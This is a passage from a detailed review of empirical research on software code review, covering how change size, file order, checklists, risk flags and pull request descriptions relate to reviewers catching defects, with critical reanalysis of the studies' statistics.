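If a reviewer catches 80% of defects regardless of how many a change contains, the chance that at least one gets through is 20% for a change with one defect, 49% with three, and 89% with ten. The Mozilla study recorded only whether a change had let a bug through, so it can't show whether the review was less effective or the change had more defects.

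SZZ probably exaggerates the effect of size, because later repairs are more likely to touch a change with more lines. Mozilla's tracker also mixed bug reports with feature requests, and the researchers treated every later change as a repair, so code could count as buggy because somebody extended it. This also makes the 54% figure unreliable. Earlier studies of Mozilla using similar methods found 30% and 42%.

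In two of the study's four data sets, reviews with more comments from the reviewer were more likely to have missed a bug. Presumably this is because difficult changes prompt more comments and make bugs harder to find, not because commenting makes reviewers overlook them. Difficulty could also produce a correlation between size and missed bugs, even if size itself had no effect.

Such associations may also fail to hold elsewhere, as Krutauz and colleagues found with the apparent effect of review on Qt and Chrome. Component size predicted later defects more consistently there, but this would be expected if more code simply means more defects, so it isn't evidence that reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

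Counting the defects that reviewers found, instead of those they missed, can make reviews of large changes look better than they are. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) reports that reviewers in six projects found more defects in larger changes. Baum and colleagues think this result combines two opposing effects, more defects to find and a lower chance of finding each. If a reviewer finds three of the four defects in a 100-line change and six of the 16 in a 400-line change, the number found doubles while the detection rate falls from 75% to 38%. The detection rate can't be calculated from the projects' records because they don't include the defects that reviewers missed.

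### Security defects in Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) addresses part of this problem by including only changes known to contain a security defect. It compares 516 reviews in which someone caught the defect with 374 in which nobody did, all from Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system. Because every change in the study has a defect, large changes can't look worse merely because they are more likely to contain one.

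Reviewers were less likely to catch the defect when a change touched more directories (folders of files). This was the strongest factor that Paul and colleagues examined. They interpret their odds ratio of 0.76 as the effect of one more directory, which would lower an even chance of catching the defect to 43%. The numbers of directories, files and changed lines were so closely correlated that the researchers kept only directories in their model. Their result could therefore reflect how widely a change is spread, how long it is, or both.

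The way the researchers assembled the two groups may have created some of the difference. They found caught defects by searching review comments for 105 security-related words and checking the results by hand. For missed defects, they started from the bug tracker and used a version of SZZ to trace fixes back to the changes that may have introduced the defects. When several earlier changes could have been responsible, the method favoured those that had contributed the most lines. This tends to put large changes in the missed group, although the researchers also inspected these cases by hand. Because the two groups come from separate searches, the 516 caught defects out of 890 (58%) also don't measure the share of security defects that Chromium OS reviewers catch.

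The kinds of defect that reviewers missed resemble the difficult ones in Baum and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which can be recognised from a single line. They caught only three of 65 cases in which a program used a resource after releasing it, where a reader has to follow the resource through the code. These counts also depend on the search method. The keywords included the names of several dangerous functions, which made comments about them easy to find. They did not include "validate", so some comments about checking users' input may have been missed, and only nine of the 81 defects of that kind appear among those caught. The contrast between local and wide-ranging defects is probably real, but these figures likely exaggerate it.

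### Does splitting a change help?

A team that limits the size of changes still has to review the same amount of code, in more pieces. The advice to keep changes small therefore rests on the assumption that reviewers find more defects in a large piece of work when it arrives in parts.

Early evidence that dividing changes helps reviewers find defects was encouraging but indirect. Tao and Kim (2015) wrote a program that separates unrelated edits and tested it on students. According to di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, the students did better on review-related tasks when the changes were separated, and took about the same time. Barnett and colleagues (2015) found that developers understood changes better when a tool divided them. Better understanding should help reviewers find defects, but these results don't establish that the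 reviewers found more.

Di Biase and colleagues then recruited 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students for an experiment in reviewing edits to a small arcade game. The edits gave one enemy a new behaviour and reorganised some code that all the enemies shared. They totalled about 100 lines in seven files and included three planted functional defects. A random half of the participants received all the edits in one pull request. The other half received them in two, one for the new behaviour and one for the reorganisation. Before the review, everyone added three features to the game to get to know its code.

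| Total for 14 reviewers | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes | 0.66 |

Reviewers found slightly fewer defects when changes were split, though a difference this small could easily be chance. They also didn't understand the purpose of the edits any better. The only significant benefit was fewer false alarms, cases in which a reviewer reported a problem in correct code. This result rests on seven comments in total, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes. Its p-value of 0.03 would no longer count as significant after a standard correction for the three kinds of comment alone.

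With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval from 26 percentage points worse to 12 points better. An improvement of 24 points, the gap between small and larger changes in Baum and colleagues' experiment, therefore looks unlikely for these edits, but an improvement of ten points, which most teams would welcome, is still plausible. There was also little room for a difference to show, because only one participant found the third defect.

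More importantly, the unsplit change was already small. Its 100 lines were within SmartBear's limit of 200 and took about 15 minutes to review. Di Biase and colleagues tested whether it helps to split a small change that has two purposes, which is closer to testing McLoughlin's "one logical change" rule than a limit on lines. Their null result suggests that the rule doesn't help much with small changes. It has little bearing on whether to split a change of 2,000 lines, where a reviewer might run out of time or patience.

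Splitting a change that size may both help and hurt. Reviewers are more likely to read slowly when each piece fits into half an hour, and Kemerer and Paulk's results suggest that this matters. But splitting can separate the two halves of a delocalized defect. If one pull request defines a function and another calls it with the arguments in the wrong order, the reviewer of the second has to remember or look up the first, perhaps days later. In Di Biase and colleagues' recordings, reviewers of the split version searched more for context. They also typically took longer to find a second defect after the first, which the researchers attributed to switching between pull requests, although this difference was not statistically significant.

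Reviewers seem to find a larger share of the defects when there is less to read and connect. The evidence that splitting a large change helps is weaker, because none of these experiments divided a truly large change and showed that fewer defects got through.

### How large changes are in practice

Most changes are already small. Di Biase and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen, in which the median GitHub pull request changed 20 lines, and a 2018 study by Sadowski and colleagues, in which reviews at Google almost always covered very small changes. At Mozilla, the median change was 34 lines, and 95% of changes had no more than 650.

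The averages are much higher than the medians because a few changes are huge. Mozilla's largest change had about 1.1 million lines and imported an entire outside library. The GitHub average was just under 500 lines, about 25 times the median.

A team can have mostly small changes and still review most of its code in large ones. If 95 out of 100 changes have 40 lines each and the other five have 2,000 each, those five contain 72% of the code. A 400-line limit would affect only those five changes, but it would alter how the team reviews most of its code. The effect of splitting is least certain for changes this large.

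## Where does attention go within a long change?

Reviewers give more attention to the files at the top of a change than to those at the bottom. In a controlled experiment, reviewers found 57% of the defects in the first of five files and 40% of those in the last. Reviewers' comments in real projects follow the same pattern, but later bug fixes show it only weakly. Researchers have tried to redirect attention with other file orders, checklists and risk flags. So far, only the flags have raised overall defect detection, and that was in one small experiment.

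### How reviewers move through the files

Review tools such as GitHub and Gerrit list changed files alphabetically, by folder and then by name. If the online shop revised its delivery charges, alphabetical order might put `admin/labels` in front of the reviewer first, then `checkout/delivery`, which contains the new rule, and finally `tests/delivery`.

Many reviewers, though not most, go through the files in a change alphabetically. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, the great majority of whom had more than seven years' experience, and found that 42.4% review multi-file changes in this order. The others start with the most important files, keep related files together, or use some other system. The paper also cites an analysis of over 23,000 pull requests that is consistent with the survey. Reviewers' comments departed from alphabetical order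 in 44.6% of them.

Experts may be the least likely to read from top to bottom. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed and interviewed people whom others had recommended as great reviewers. They worked opportunistically, choosing what to look at as their understanding of the change developed.

Whatever order a reviewer chooses, some file comes last. One surveyed developer wrote, "By the time I reach the bottom, I'm tired."

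### Comments thin out down the list

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) measured how review comments are spread across the files in a change. They collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub, only 12% of which had any human review comments. They focused on changes with up to ten files and counted only the first comment in each discussion, so that a long argument about one file would not distort the totals.

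Files further down the list received fewer comments, but the correlation was weak (−0.20). It was weaker still (−0.15) when the researchers considered only the code as first submitted.

Factors other than position explain some of this. Test files, for example, tend to come late in the alphabet and attract few comments wherever they are. The researchers adjusted for test files, the number of lines added and deleted, and the number of people commenting. Their published coefficients imply that, after these adjustments, the last file in a ten-file change had about 27% lower odds of receiving any comment than the first. Being a test file lowered the odds more, by about half.

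Reviewers who notice a repeated problem may also comment only where they first see it, which would give the early files more comments. Fregnan and colleagues checked 100 pull requests for such comments and found them in eight, too few to explain much of the pattern. The more serious limitation is that a file may have no comments because it has no faults.

### The same defect, first or last

Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of a file's position from the effect of its contents. They wrote a change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and planted one functional defect in the first file and another in the last. For a random half of the participants, they swapped these two files by renaming them. Participants reviewed the change as they normally would and did not know about the defects. The analysis covers 106 people, 72 of them software developers.

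One defect resembles the mistake in the online shop. According to the documentation of a discount function, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code gives the discount only to those above level 2. The other defect is a missing `break`, the instruction that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculates the shipping cost for the UK, continues into the next case and doubles the result.

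| Participants who found the defect | File shown first | File shown last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount boundary | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 25 points |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 9 points |
| Both defects together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) | 17 points |

Fregnan and colleagues report the result for the discount defect as 64% lower odds of finding it in the last file. This is a difference in odds, not in probability. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who missed it:

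- first file: 34 ÷ 22 = 1.55
- last file: 18 ÷ 32 = 0.56

The odds of finding the defect fell by 64%, but the probability fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of 25 percentage points, or 41% in relative terms.

Later papers have quoted the figure imprecisely. Rahman and colleagues write in their survey that developers were 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file, which overstates the drop. They also write that reviewers were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file, which happens to be close to correct, since 61% is about 69% more than 36%. They don't mention with either claim that the figure applies to only one of the two defects.

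The effect on the discount defect is probably real (p = 0.011), but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 6 to 43 percentage points. The difference for the missing `break` could easily be chance (p = 0.35), with an interval from 10 points in favour of the last file to 28 points in favour of the first.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters more for defects that take more effort to find. To find the discount defect, a reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation, whereas an experienced programmer can recognize a missing `break` as a familiar pattern. One participant who missed the discount defect said, "I didn't read the JavaDoc [documentation] carefully enough". The explanation is plausible, but with a sample this size, the difference between a 25-point and a 9-point effect could be due to chance.

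The experiment also recorded which files were on the screen. The first file was visible for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Part of this difference may be time participants spent orienting themselves, since a file can be visible without anyone reading it. When the researchers showed participants the defects afterwards, about three quarters said that position had not influenced whether they found them.

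These results come from a change of about 250 lines, well within SmartBear's limit of 400. Attention might fall further over 30 files, but the experiment can't show by how much. The researchers also avoided links between distant files, so participants had little reason to read the files out of order. In a real change, a reviewer who follows a function call from the first file to the last would see part of the last file early.

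### Later bug fixes in 330,343 pull requests

In *Does Order Matter?*, published in September 2026, Rahman, Codabux and Roy tested whether a file's position affects defects in real projects. They took 330,343 merged pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 GitHub projects. They counted a review as having missed a bug in a file if the next pull request that modified the file included a bug fix to it.

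By this measure, reviewers had missed a bug in 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in position 30. The percentages cover only the 756,814 files that somebody modified again, so they don't mean that more than half of all reviewed files contain a missed bug.

Files with a later bug fix had an average position of 8.95 in the list, compared with 8.58 for the others. This association is statistically significant because the sample is huge, but the correlation between position and later fixes was only 0.02, so a file's position is practically useless for predicting whether it will need a fix.

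A small effect on later fixes is consistent with the larger effect in the experiment, because most files have no defect for a reviewer to miss. Suppose one file in ten contains a defect before review. At the experiment's combined detection rates, reviewers would miss a defect in 4.3% of first files and 6.0% of last files. A 17-percentage-point difference in detection would therefore change the share of files with a missed defect by less than two points. This difference would be even smaller when reviewers choose their own order.

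Even the small rise in the records may come from change size rather than position. Only very large changes have a thirtieth file, so the figure for position 30 leaves out the smaller changes that count toward the figure for position 1. Changes with more than 20 files had a rate above 59% overall. Isolating the effect of position would require comparing early and late files within changes of the same size.

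### Why very small changes also did badly

The rate of later bug fixes was above 60% for changes with two or three files, fell to 35.1% for changes with ten, and rose again for the largest. Rahman, Codabux and Roy suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context to judge whether it is correct, while a very large one may be more than they can take in.

A simpler explanation for the small changes is that they are more often repairs. A file that someone has just repaired is more likely to need another repair, either because the first fix was incomplete or because the code is troublesome. Small changes would then have a high rate even if their reviewers missed no more than usual.

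The low rate at ten files is harder to explain. It is more than 20 percentage points below the overall average of 57.5%, and neither context nor attention seems likely to improve so much around ten files and then worsen again. A project that regularly makes routine updates to the same ten files could produce this dip, but this is a guess.

### Why commented files were not safer

*Does Order Matter?* also found that each additional file in a change lowered the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7%, and these reductions compound. If a file in a two-file change has a 20% chance of a comment, the same file in a twelve-file change has a chance of about 9%. Reviewers of the larger change would comment on more files on average (about 1.1 instead of 0.4), but they would also leave more files without a comment (almost eleven instead of fewer than two).

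Files with comments needed slightly more repairs later than files without them. After adjusting for the size of the change, the researchers found that files with a later bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment. They call this an "attention-effectiveness gap" and conclude that comments are a poor sign that a review has prevented defects.

That conclusion is fair, but the result doesn't show that commenting is useless. Difficult files attract more comments and also break more often, as in the Mozilla study. Suppose that, without comments, 70% of difficult files and 40% of simple ones would need a later fix. If reviewers comment only on the difficult files and this lowers the 70% to 60%, the comments have helped, yet the files with comments still need fixes more often than the files without them.

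### Is a later bug fix a missed defect?

Rahman, Codabux and Roy identified bug fixes by searching the messages developers attach to their edits for words such as "bug", "fix", "error" and "crash". Two experienced developers checked 384 of these labels and agreed with at least 96% of them. Their agreement supports the labeling of edits as bug fixes, but it doesn't show whether the previous change to the file introduced the bug.

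The SZZ algorithm used in the Mozilla study at least traces the lines that a fix alters. The method in *Does Order Matter?* only requires the fix to be in the same file. So if a developer renames a variable in January and a colleague fixes a five-year-old bug elsewhere in that file in March, the method counts the January review as having missed the bug.

The method can also attribute a real miss to the wrong review. Suppose reviewers overlook a defect in January, someone adds an unrelated feature to the file in February, and a developer fixes the defect in March. The method then attributes the miss to the February review and counts the January review as clean. The researchers acknowledge this problem and describe their labels as a practical proxy.

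Random mislabelling makes a real effect look smaller, so position could matter more than it appears to in these records. Mixing large and small changes could instead make position appear to matter when it doesn't. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues is much smaller, but it is better evidence on detection because the researchers knew where the defects were.

### Changing the order of the files

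Moving one file up the list moves another down, so if all files were equally difficult and equally likely to contain defects, a new order would mostly change which defects reviewers miss. For reviewers to find more defects overall, the new order has to put the riskiest files where reviewers are most attentive or make the whole change easier to understand.

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 53.9% of developers who gave an opinion considered alphabetical file order suboptimal, and only 10.2% considered it optimal. The most popular alternative was to order files by dependency, so that reviewers could follow the code from a general interface to its details and tests. Grouping files by module came next. Either order could plausibly help reviewers find defects that span several files, by placing the files involved closer together.

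The survey doesn't show that these orders help people find defects, and its abstract makes the problem sound more established than the answers justify. The abstract reports that 63.9% were concerned that the default order may cause them to miss bugs. But when Rahman and colleagues asked whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect bugs, only about 8% answered "yes", and most of the rest of the 63.9% answered "maybe". The abstract also reports that 57.6% experience more context switching, but in the results this is the share of reviewers who don't go through files alphabetically.

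Reviewers' opinions are a weak guide here. Most participants in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment believed that position had not affected them, but the group results showed that it had for at least one defect.

Davila and Nunes summarise an experiment that directly tested the effect of reading order. Reviewers who read the tests before the production code, the code that customers run, found more of the defects in the tests than other reviewers did, and the same proportion of those in the production code.

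### Checklists and reading strategies

A checklist directs reviewers' attention by listing what to look for, and a reading strategy also specifies where to look and in what order. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) tested both on 67 professional developers from an outsourcing company in India, who reviewed the same three changes as in Baum and colleagues' experiment.

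One group had no guidance. Another had a checklist of 18 items beside the code. A third had a guided version of the checklist, in which the tool went through the change class by class and method by method, highlighted the relevant code and showed only the items that applied to it. This group had to tick off each item before continuing.

| | No guidance (29 people) | Checklist (23) | Guided checklist (15) |
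|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, small change | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Defects found, change A | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Defects found, change B | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Defects found, all three | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Average total time | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

Neither form of guidance clearly raised detection overall. The confidence interval for the plain checklist runs from 4.5 percentage points worse than no guidance to 9.9 points better. The guided checklist did significantly better than no guidance on the small change, but this result comes from 15 people and three defects and is one of many comparisons in the paper. On change B, people with the plain checklist found more defects for the time they spent.

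People using the guided checklist took 61% longer on average than people without guidance, but found practically the same share of defects. A few very slow reviews account for much of the difference in average time, and the medians were 53 minutes with the guided checklist and 42 without it.

Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment is a poor test of what checklists could do for capable reviewers, because its participants found so few defects. In every change that Baum and colleagues' reviewers checked, they found at least four times the share of defects that the group without guidance found in this experiment. Most of Gonçalves and colleagues' participants did not regularly review code, and more than half had worked over eight hours that day. A checklist question about boundary conditions can't help a reviewer who doesn't understand the code well enough to answer it.

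The conditions were favourable in another respect, because the researchers made sure that at least one checklist item was relevant to each defect. A team can't do that for defects it doesn't know about. Earlier studies of formal inspection, which Gonçalves and colleagues review, also had conflicting results on whether step-by-step strategies improve on simpler methods.

### Risk flags

A risk flag marks code that deserves more suspicion, without identifying a fault. Yu, Cogo and colleagues built Gherald, a prototype that rates the risk of a change from its history (*Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, 2024). It shows how experienced the author is with the project and the files, and how often the modified files and methods have had bugs.

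Each participant received three small changes from Apache Commons Lang, a Java utility library. Two contained defects that the project's developers discovered later. Participants first ranked the changes by risk and then reviewed them for functional defects, either with Gherald or without it.

With Gherald, 13 of 26 people found at least one known defect, compared with 5 of 22 without it. On average, participants found 30% of the known defects with the tool and 12% without it. Those with the tool also ranked the changes more accurately by risk. Unlike the checklist experiment, this one found an improvement in defect detection.

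The evidence is still thin. Yu and colleagues calculated beforehand that they would need 106 participants, but analyzed only 48. They reported a p-value of 0.03 from a one-tailed test, which tests only for improvement. A two-tailed test, which also tests for harm, would give about 0.06. They also excluded 42 of the 90 people who completed the experiment, including some who said they had not fully understood the code. If the tool affected who understood the code or took the task seriously, these exclusions could have made the groups less comparable.

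Gherald showed no clear benefit for the hardest defects, which involved unusual number formats, but very few people reviewed those changes. A flag may also make reviewers less careful with code that the tool rates as safe. The overall improvement already reflects any such loss, but it was measured on only three small changes, one of which had no known defect. The experiment suggests that a warning can help reviewers find defects, but because none of the changes was long, it doesn't show that a warning can make reviewers read the last of thirty files more carefully.

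## How do reviewers use the author's description, and does a better one improve the review?

Most reviewers start with the author's description and use it to work out what the code is supposed to do. Developers find a well-described change easier to review, and open-source projects are somewhat more likely to merge a change if its description has certain content. It is unclear whether better descriptions also help reviewers catch more defects, because the studies of real descriptions recorded opinions, comments, speed and merges, but none counted the defects that reviewers missed.

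### Understanding the change

Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft employees from 16 product teams review real changes, and interviewed them. They also classified 570 review comments and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. In both surveys, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. But the clearest difficulty in the interviews was understanding the change, and one senior developer said the hardest part was "understanding the reason of the change". Understanding was also the second most common subject of the comments, while defects came fourth.

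The programmers rated how much understanding each purpose of review requires. They rated finding defects highest, followed by suggesting a different solution, and everything else much lower. Bacchelli and Bird think this helps explain why reviewers comment so much on readability and so little on defects. A reviewer can object to a variable's name without knowing what the change is for, but needs to know that to tell whether a delivery charge is correct. The explanation is reasonable, but it is based on opinions, and the study didn't test whether reviewers who understood a change better found more of its defects.

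Reviewers who already know the code need the description less. Some of the people Bacchelli and Bird observed read it thoroughly, while others went straight to a particular file, often because they owned it. The careful readers took noticeably longer to write their first comment, and some still had to ask why the change was necessary. This is more likely because people read the description closely when they don't know the code than because descriptions are useless or harmful, and 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review.

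When the description wasn't enough, reviewers ran the code, sent emails or, 20% to 40% of the time, went to talk to the author. These conversations don't appear in the review tool, so a repository study can't show how much a reviewer learned from them.

*Code Review Comprehension* reports on 25 reviews that ten experienced reviewers carried out from their own queues. In 23 of them, the reviewers gathered context before inspecting the code, and in the other two they already had it. They used the title and description in 21 reviews, the issue tracker (the project's list of reported problems and planned work) in 11, and earlier discussion of the change in ten. From this they formed an expectation of what the author had done and an idea of what a good solution would look like, then compared the code with both. A misleading description could therefore affect the whole review. However, the reviewers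 were thinking aloud for a researcher, and one said this had possibly made the review more thorough than usual.

### What reviewers ask

Reviewers' questions show what they couldn't find in the description or the code. *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2018) analysed 900 discussions that began with a reviewer's question, 300 each from the open-source projects OpenStack, Android and Qt. It identified seven kinds of information that reviewers needed, illustrated here with invented questions about the online shop's delivery charges.

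| What the reviewer wants to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether an alternative would work | Could we read the limit from the settings file? |
| Whether the reviewer has understood correctly | So this also applies to customers without an account? |
| The rationale | Why do we calculate this in the browser? |
| The context of the code | Which other pages call this function? |
| Whether an edit is necessary | Don't we already check for an empty basket? |
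| Who has the right expertise | Could someone from the payments team look at this? |
| Whether to split the change | Can the renaming go into a separate pull request? |

The first two needs in the table were the most prominent. An author can explain the rationale in advance, and often the context, but can't anticipate every alternative a reviewer might propose. Reviewers waited a median of seven hours for an answer, so a sentence in the description could prevent hours of delay. It would save much less working time, since reviewers can do something else while they wait.

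A long description can still leave out what a reviewer needs. Pascarella and colleagues give the example of an OpenStack change for running jobs on Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. The author wrote several paragraphs on how the new code worked, which improvements it included and what remained to be done. A reviewer still had to ask how each job specifies its input and output.

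Reviewers only ask about what they know they don't understand, so a description that prompts few questions may be clear, or it may have left reviewers confident in a misreading of the change.

### What makes a change easy to review

In *What Makes a Code Change Easier to Review*, Ram, Sawant and colleagues (2018) gave ten experienced developers real pull requests to review and asked what made the task easier or harder. The developers mentioned the description more than anything else. Nine wanted the author to explain why the change was necessary as well as what it did. The tenth, who worked on an open-source project, relied on the code itself because "the code cannot lie and users do lie". Some of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees had similar doubts, and one complained that people say they are doing one thing when they are doing many more.

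Nearly all of Ram and colleagues' interviewees also preferred small changes, with a rule-of-thumb maximum of about 250 lines. The developer who distrusted descriptions disagreed here too, preferring to measure a change by how much functionality it adds, which is close to McLoughlin's "one logical change" rule.

Ram and colleagues then collected ratings from 35 reviewers, who scored 98 changes they had just reviewed from one to five stars for ease of review. When reviewers praised the description or the size, they mostly gave four or five stars. One reviewer liked how small a change was but gave it one star because it had no description. The researchers concluded that the description, the size and a tidy commit history (the saved steps that make up the change) contribute most to what they call reviewability.

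Reviewability measures effort, and an easy review may not be an effective one. Reviewers might rate a change as easy to review because they understood it well, or because nothing in it prompted them to look harder. Most of the 98 changes came without tests, yet reviewers found most of those easy to review. Tests help a team find defects, so a change can feel easy to review while lacking something that would make it safer.

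### Three jobs of a description

A description gives the reviewer the purpose of the change, context that the diff lacks, and directions for reading.

The intention gives the reviewer something to judge the code against. In the shop's original repair, the diff changes "greater than 50" to "50 or more", which on its own could be a correction or a mistake. Once the author writes that orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free, the reviewer can check whether they do.

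Context is what the reviewer can't see in the changed lines, such as the customer's complaint, the alternatives the author rejected, or the tests the author ran by hand. In a fifth of the sessions in *Code Review Comprehension*, reviewers had to look at other pull requests to get enough context. An author who summarises or links to those pull requests saves reviewers the search.

Directions for reading can be as simple as "start with `checkout/delivery`; everything else is renaming". One expert, whose colleague had suggested going through a change commit by commit, did so and explained, "I would at least give it a try without even thinking about it". Such directions could help reviewers keep their attention on the important parts of a long change, because the author usually knows which files matter most. But the author has overlooked any undiscovered defects, and if the "renaming" contains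 one, the reviewer may skim or skip it. The Gherald tool bases its warnings on the history of the code rather than on the author's directions.

### What a comparison with the description can reveal

A reviewer who checks code against its description can find places where the two differ, but not faults that they share. Suppose the shop's terms promise free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more after discounts, and four different faults could occur in a change to the checkout page:

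| Fault | In the description | In the code | Does comparing them reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in the code | 50 euros or more | More than 50 euros | Yes |
| Undeclared edit | No mention of express delivery | Express delivery is free too | Only if the reviewer looks for edits that the description doesn't cover |
| Wrong intention | 50 euros or more before discounts | 50 euros or more before discounts | No |
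| Omission | No mention of the basket page | No edit to the basket page | No |

If the author's intention is wrong, a customer who uses a 20-euro voucher on a 60-euro order pays 40 euros and still gets free delivery. The code does what the author described, so a reviewer who compared every line with the description would approve it. To find the fault, the reviewer has to compare the description with something else, such as the shop's terms. Finding the omission takes knowledge of the code, as it did in the shop's original review. Cohen worried that reviewers at Cisco would play a "matching game", checking the code against the description and going no further.

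A clear description can still help a reviewer notice that the author intended the wrong thing. A colleague who knows the shop's terms will probably notice the words "before discounts" sooner than the equivalent line of code. A link to the original request also helps if someone other than the author wrote the request, because it gives the reviewer a second account of what the change should do.

Half of the experts in *Code Review Comprehension* stressed the value of agreeing on a solution with the author before the review. Discussing the solution early can expose a wrong intention before anyone writes the code, but it may also make the later review less critical. One expert said, "We already pre-agreed on solutions so I don't need to challenge so much". If the agreed solution is wrong, the review is then unlikely to reveal it.

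### What 80,000 pull requests show

Pirouzkhah, Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, studied whether the content of descriptions is related to how reviews turn out. They first collected 22 guides to writing descriptions and found eight recommended elements:

- the purpose of the change
- the reason it is necessary
- an explanation of the code
- a link to a related issue
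- the type of feedback the author wants
- a suggested order for reading the files
- an explanation of the tests
- screenshots

They then analysed about 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects in five programming languages. Every pull request had a reviewer other than its author, and in each project outside contributors had submitted at least a third of the pull requests. An AI model, Llama 3.1, identified which elements each description contained. The researchers checked its labels by hand on 100 descriptions and found them fairly accurate, except that when the model labelled a description as giving a reason, it was right only 30% of the time. They therefore left reasons out of the analysis, although the reason is what reviewers in the other studies most wanted to know. They also left out screenshots, which only suit some changes.

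About 55% of the pull requests stated a purpose, 55% explained the code and 45% linked to an issue. Only 16% asked for a specific type of feedback, and 6% suggested a reading order. Of the pull requests that included tests, 14% explained them.

The researchers compared pull requests with and without each element, allowing for differences between projects. They also controlled for the size of the change, the author's experience and workload, and several other factors. These associations remained statistically significant:

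| Outcome | Elements associated with it, and the size of the association |
|---|---|
| Merge | More likely with an explanation of the code (odds ratio 1.21) and a request for feedback (1.72) |
| Time until the pull request closes | Longer with a purpose (0.072), an explanation of the code (0.027), a link (0.047) and a request for feedback (0.176) |
| Time to first response | Longer with a purpose (0.035) and a request for feedback (0.068) |
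| Number of comments | Higher with a purpose (0.051), a link (0.046), a request for feedback (0.145) and an explanation of the tests (0.075) |
| Rounds of revision | More with a purpose (0.047), a link (0.047), a request for feedback (0.067) and an explanation of the tests (0.011) |
| Reopening after closure | None |

The figures for time, comments and revisions are regression coefficients. The paper doesn't convert them into hours or numbers of comments, so they mainly show the direction and relative strength of each association. Most are very small, and without the control variables, the six elements together explained less than 2% of the variation in any outcome. A suggested reading order had no significant association with any outcome, but so few authors suggested one that the study could easily have missed an effect.

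The strongest result is that changes were more likely to be merged when their authors asked for a particular type of feedback. Pirouzkhah and colleagues describe these changes as 64% to 72% more likely to be merged, but the percentages are increases in the odds, not the probability. In a project that merges 80% of changes without such a request, an odds ratio of 1.72 would raise the probability of a merge to 87%.

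The true association may be even smaller, because the reported odds ratio of 1.72 for requesting feedback doesn't match its regression coefficient. An odds ratio should equal *e* raised to the power of the coefficient, as the other odds ratios for merging do. The coefficient here is 0.326, which gives an odds ratio of 1.39, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. With an odds ratio of 1.39, the probability in the example would rise from 80% to 85%.

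Pirouzkhah and colleagues suggest that a request for feedback encourages more engaged discussion, which makes a merge more likely. The additional comments and revisions are consistent with this explanation. But authors who ask for specific feedback may also be more committed to getting the change accepted, and the study can't separate the effect of the request from differences among authors.

Every significant association with time linked descriptions to slower reviews, so the results don't support the advice from Google and Atlassian, cited in the paper, that good descriptions lead to faster reviews. Explaining a change probably doesn't slow down its review, though, because authors were more likely to write a description when the code was complex, and complex code takes longer to review. The paper doesn't list complexity among its controls for these comparisons.

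### What developers value in a description

Pirouzkhah and colleagues also surveyed developers and received 57 valid responses out of 64. About 60% considered descriptions very or extremely important, and 3% considered them not at all important. Respondents most often valued the purpose of the change, the reason for it and links to related issues. They least often valued a suggested reading order and a request for feedback, even though a request for feedback had the strongest association with merging.

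These answers are consistent with the results from GitHub, because an element can be valuable without affecting whether or when a project merges the change. Respondents said that descriptions helped them understand a change, find their way through the code, review more efficiently and keep a record for later. The record may be useful years after the merge. Catching defects isn't among these benefits, though a better understanding of the change could lead to it.

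The survey is small, and people with strong opinions about descriptions were probably more likely to answer it. Four fifths of the respondents were in Europe, compared with 14% of the contributors in the GitHub data.

### Why a merge is not a sign of a better review

An increase in merges can accompany an increase in missed defects. Imagine 100 changes, 20 of which contain a serious defect, reviewed first with poor descriptions and then with persuasive ones:

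| | Poor descriptions | Persuasive descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes merged, out of 80 | 60 | 75 |
| Defective changes merged, out of 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Total merged | 70 | 90 |

With persuasive descriptions, reviewers reject fewer sound changes out of confusion, but they also approve five more defective ones. A researcher who saw only the merge rate rise from 70% to 90% would conclude that the descriptions had improved the reviews.

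Longer discussions are also ambiguous, because additional comments may point to functional defects, but most review comments are about something else. Pirouzkhah and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether any element raises or lowers the detection rate. Ram and colleagues had already warned against treating acceptance as a measure of a change's quality, after finding only a weak connection between reviewability and acceptance. Their interviewees in companies said they would usually ask the author to fix an unclear change and resubmit it.

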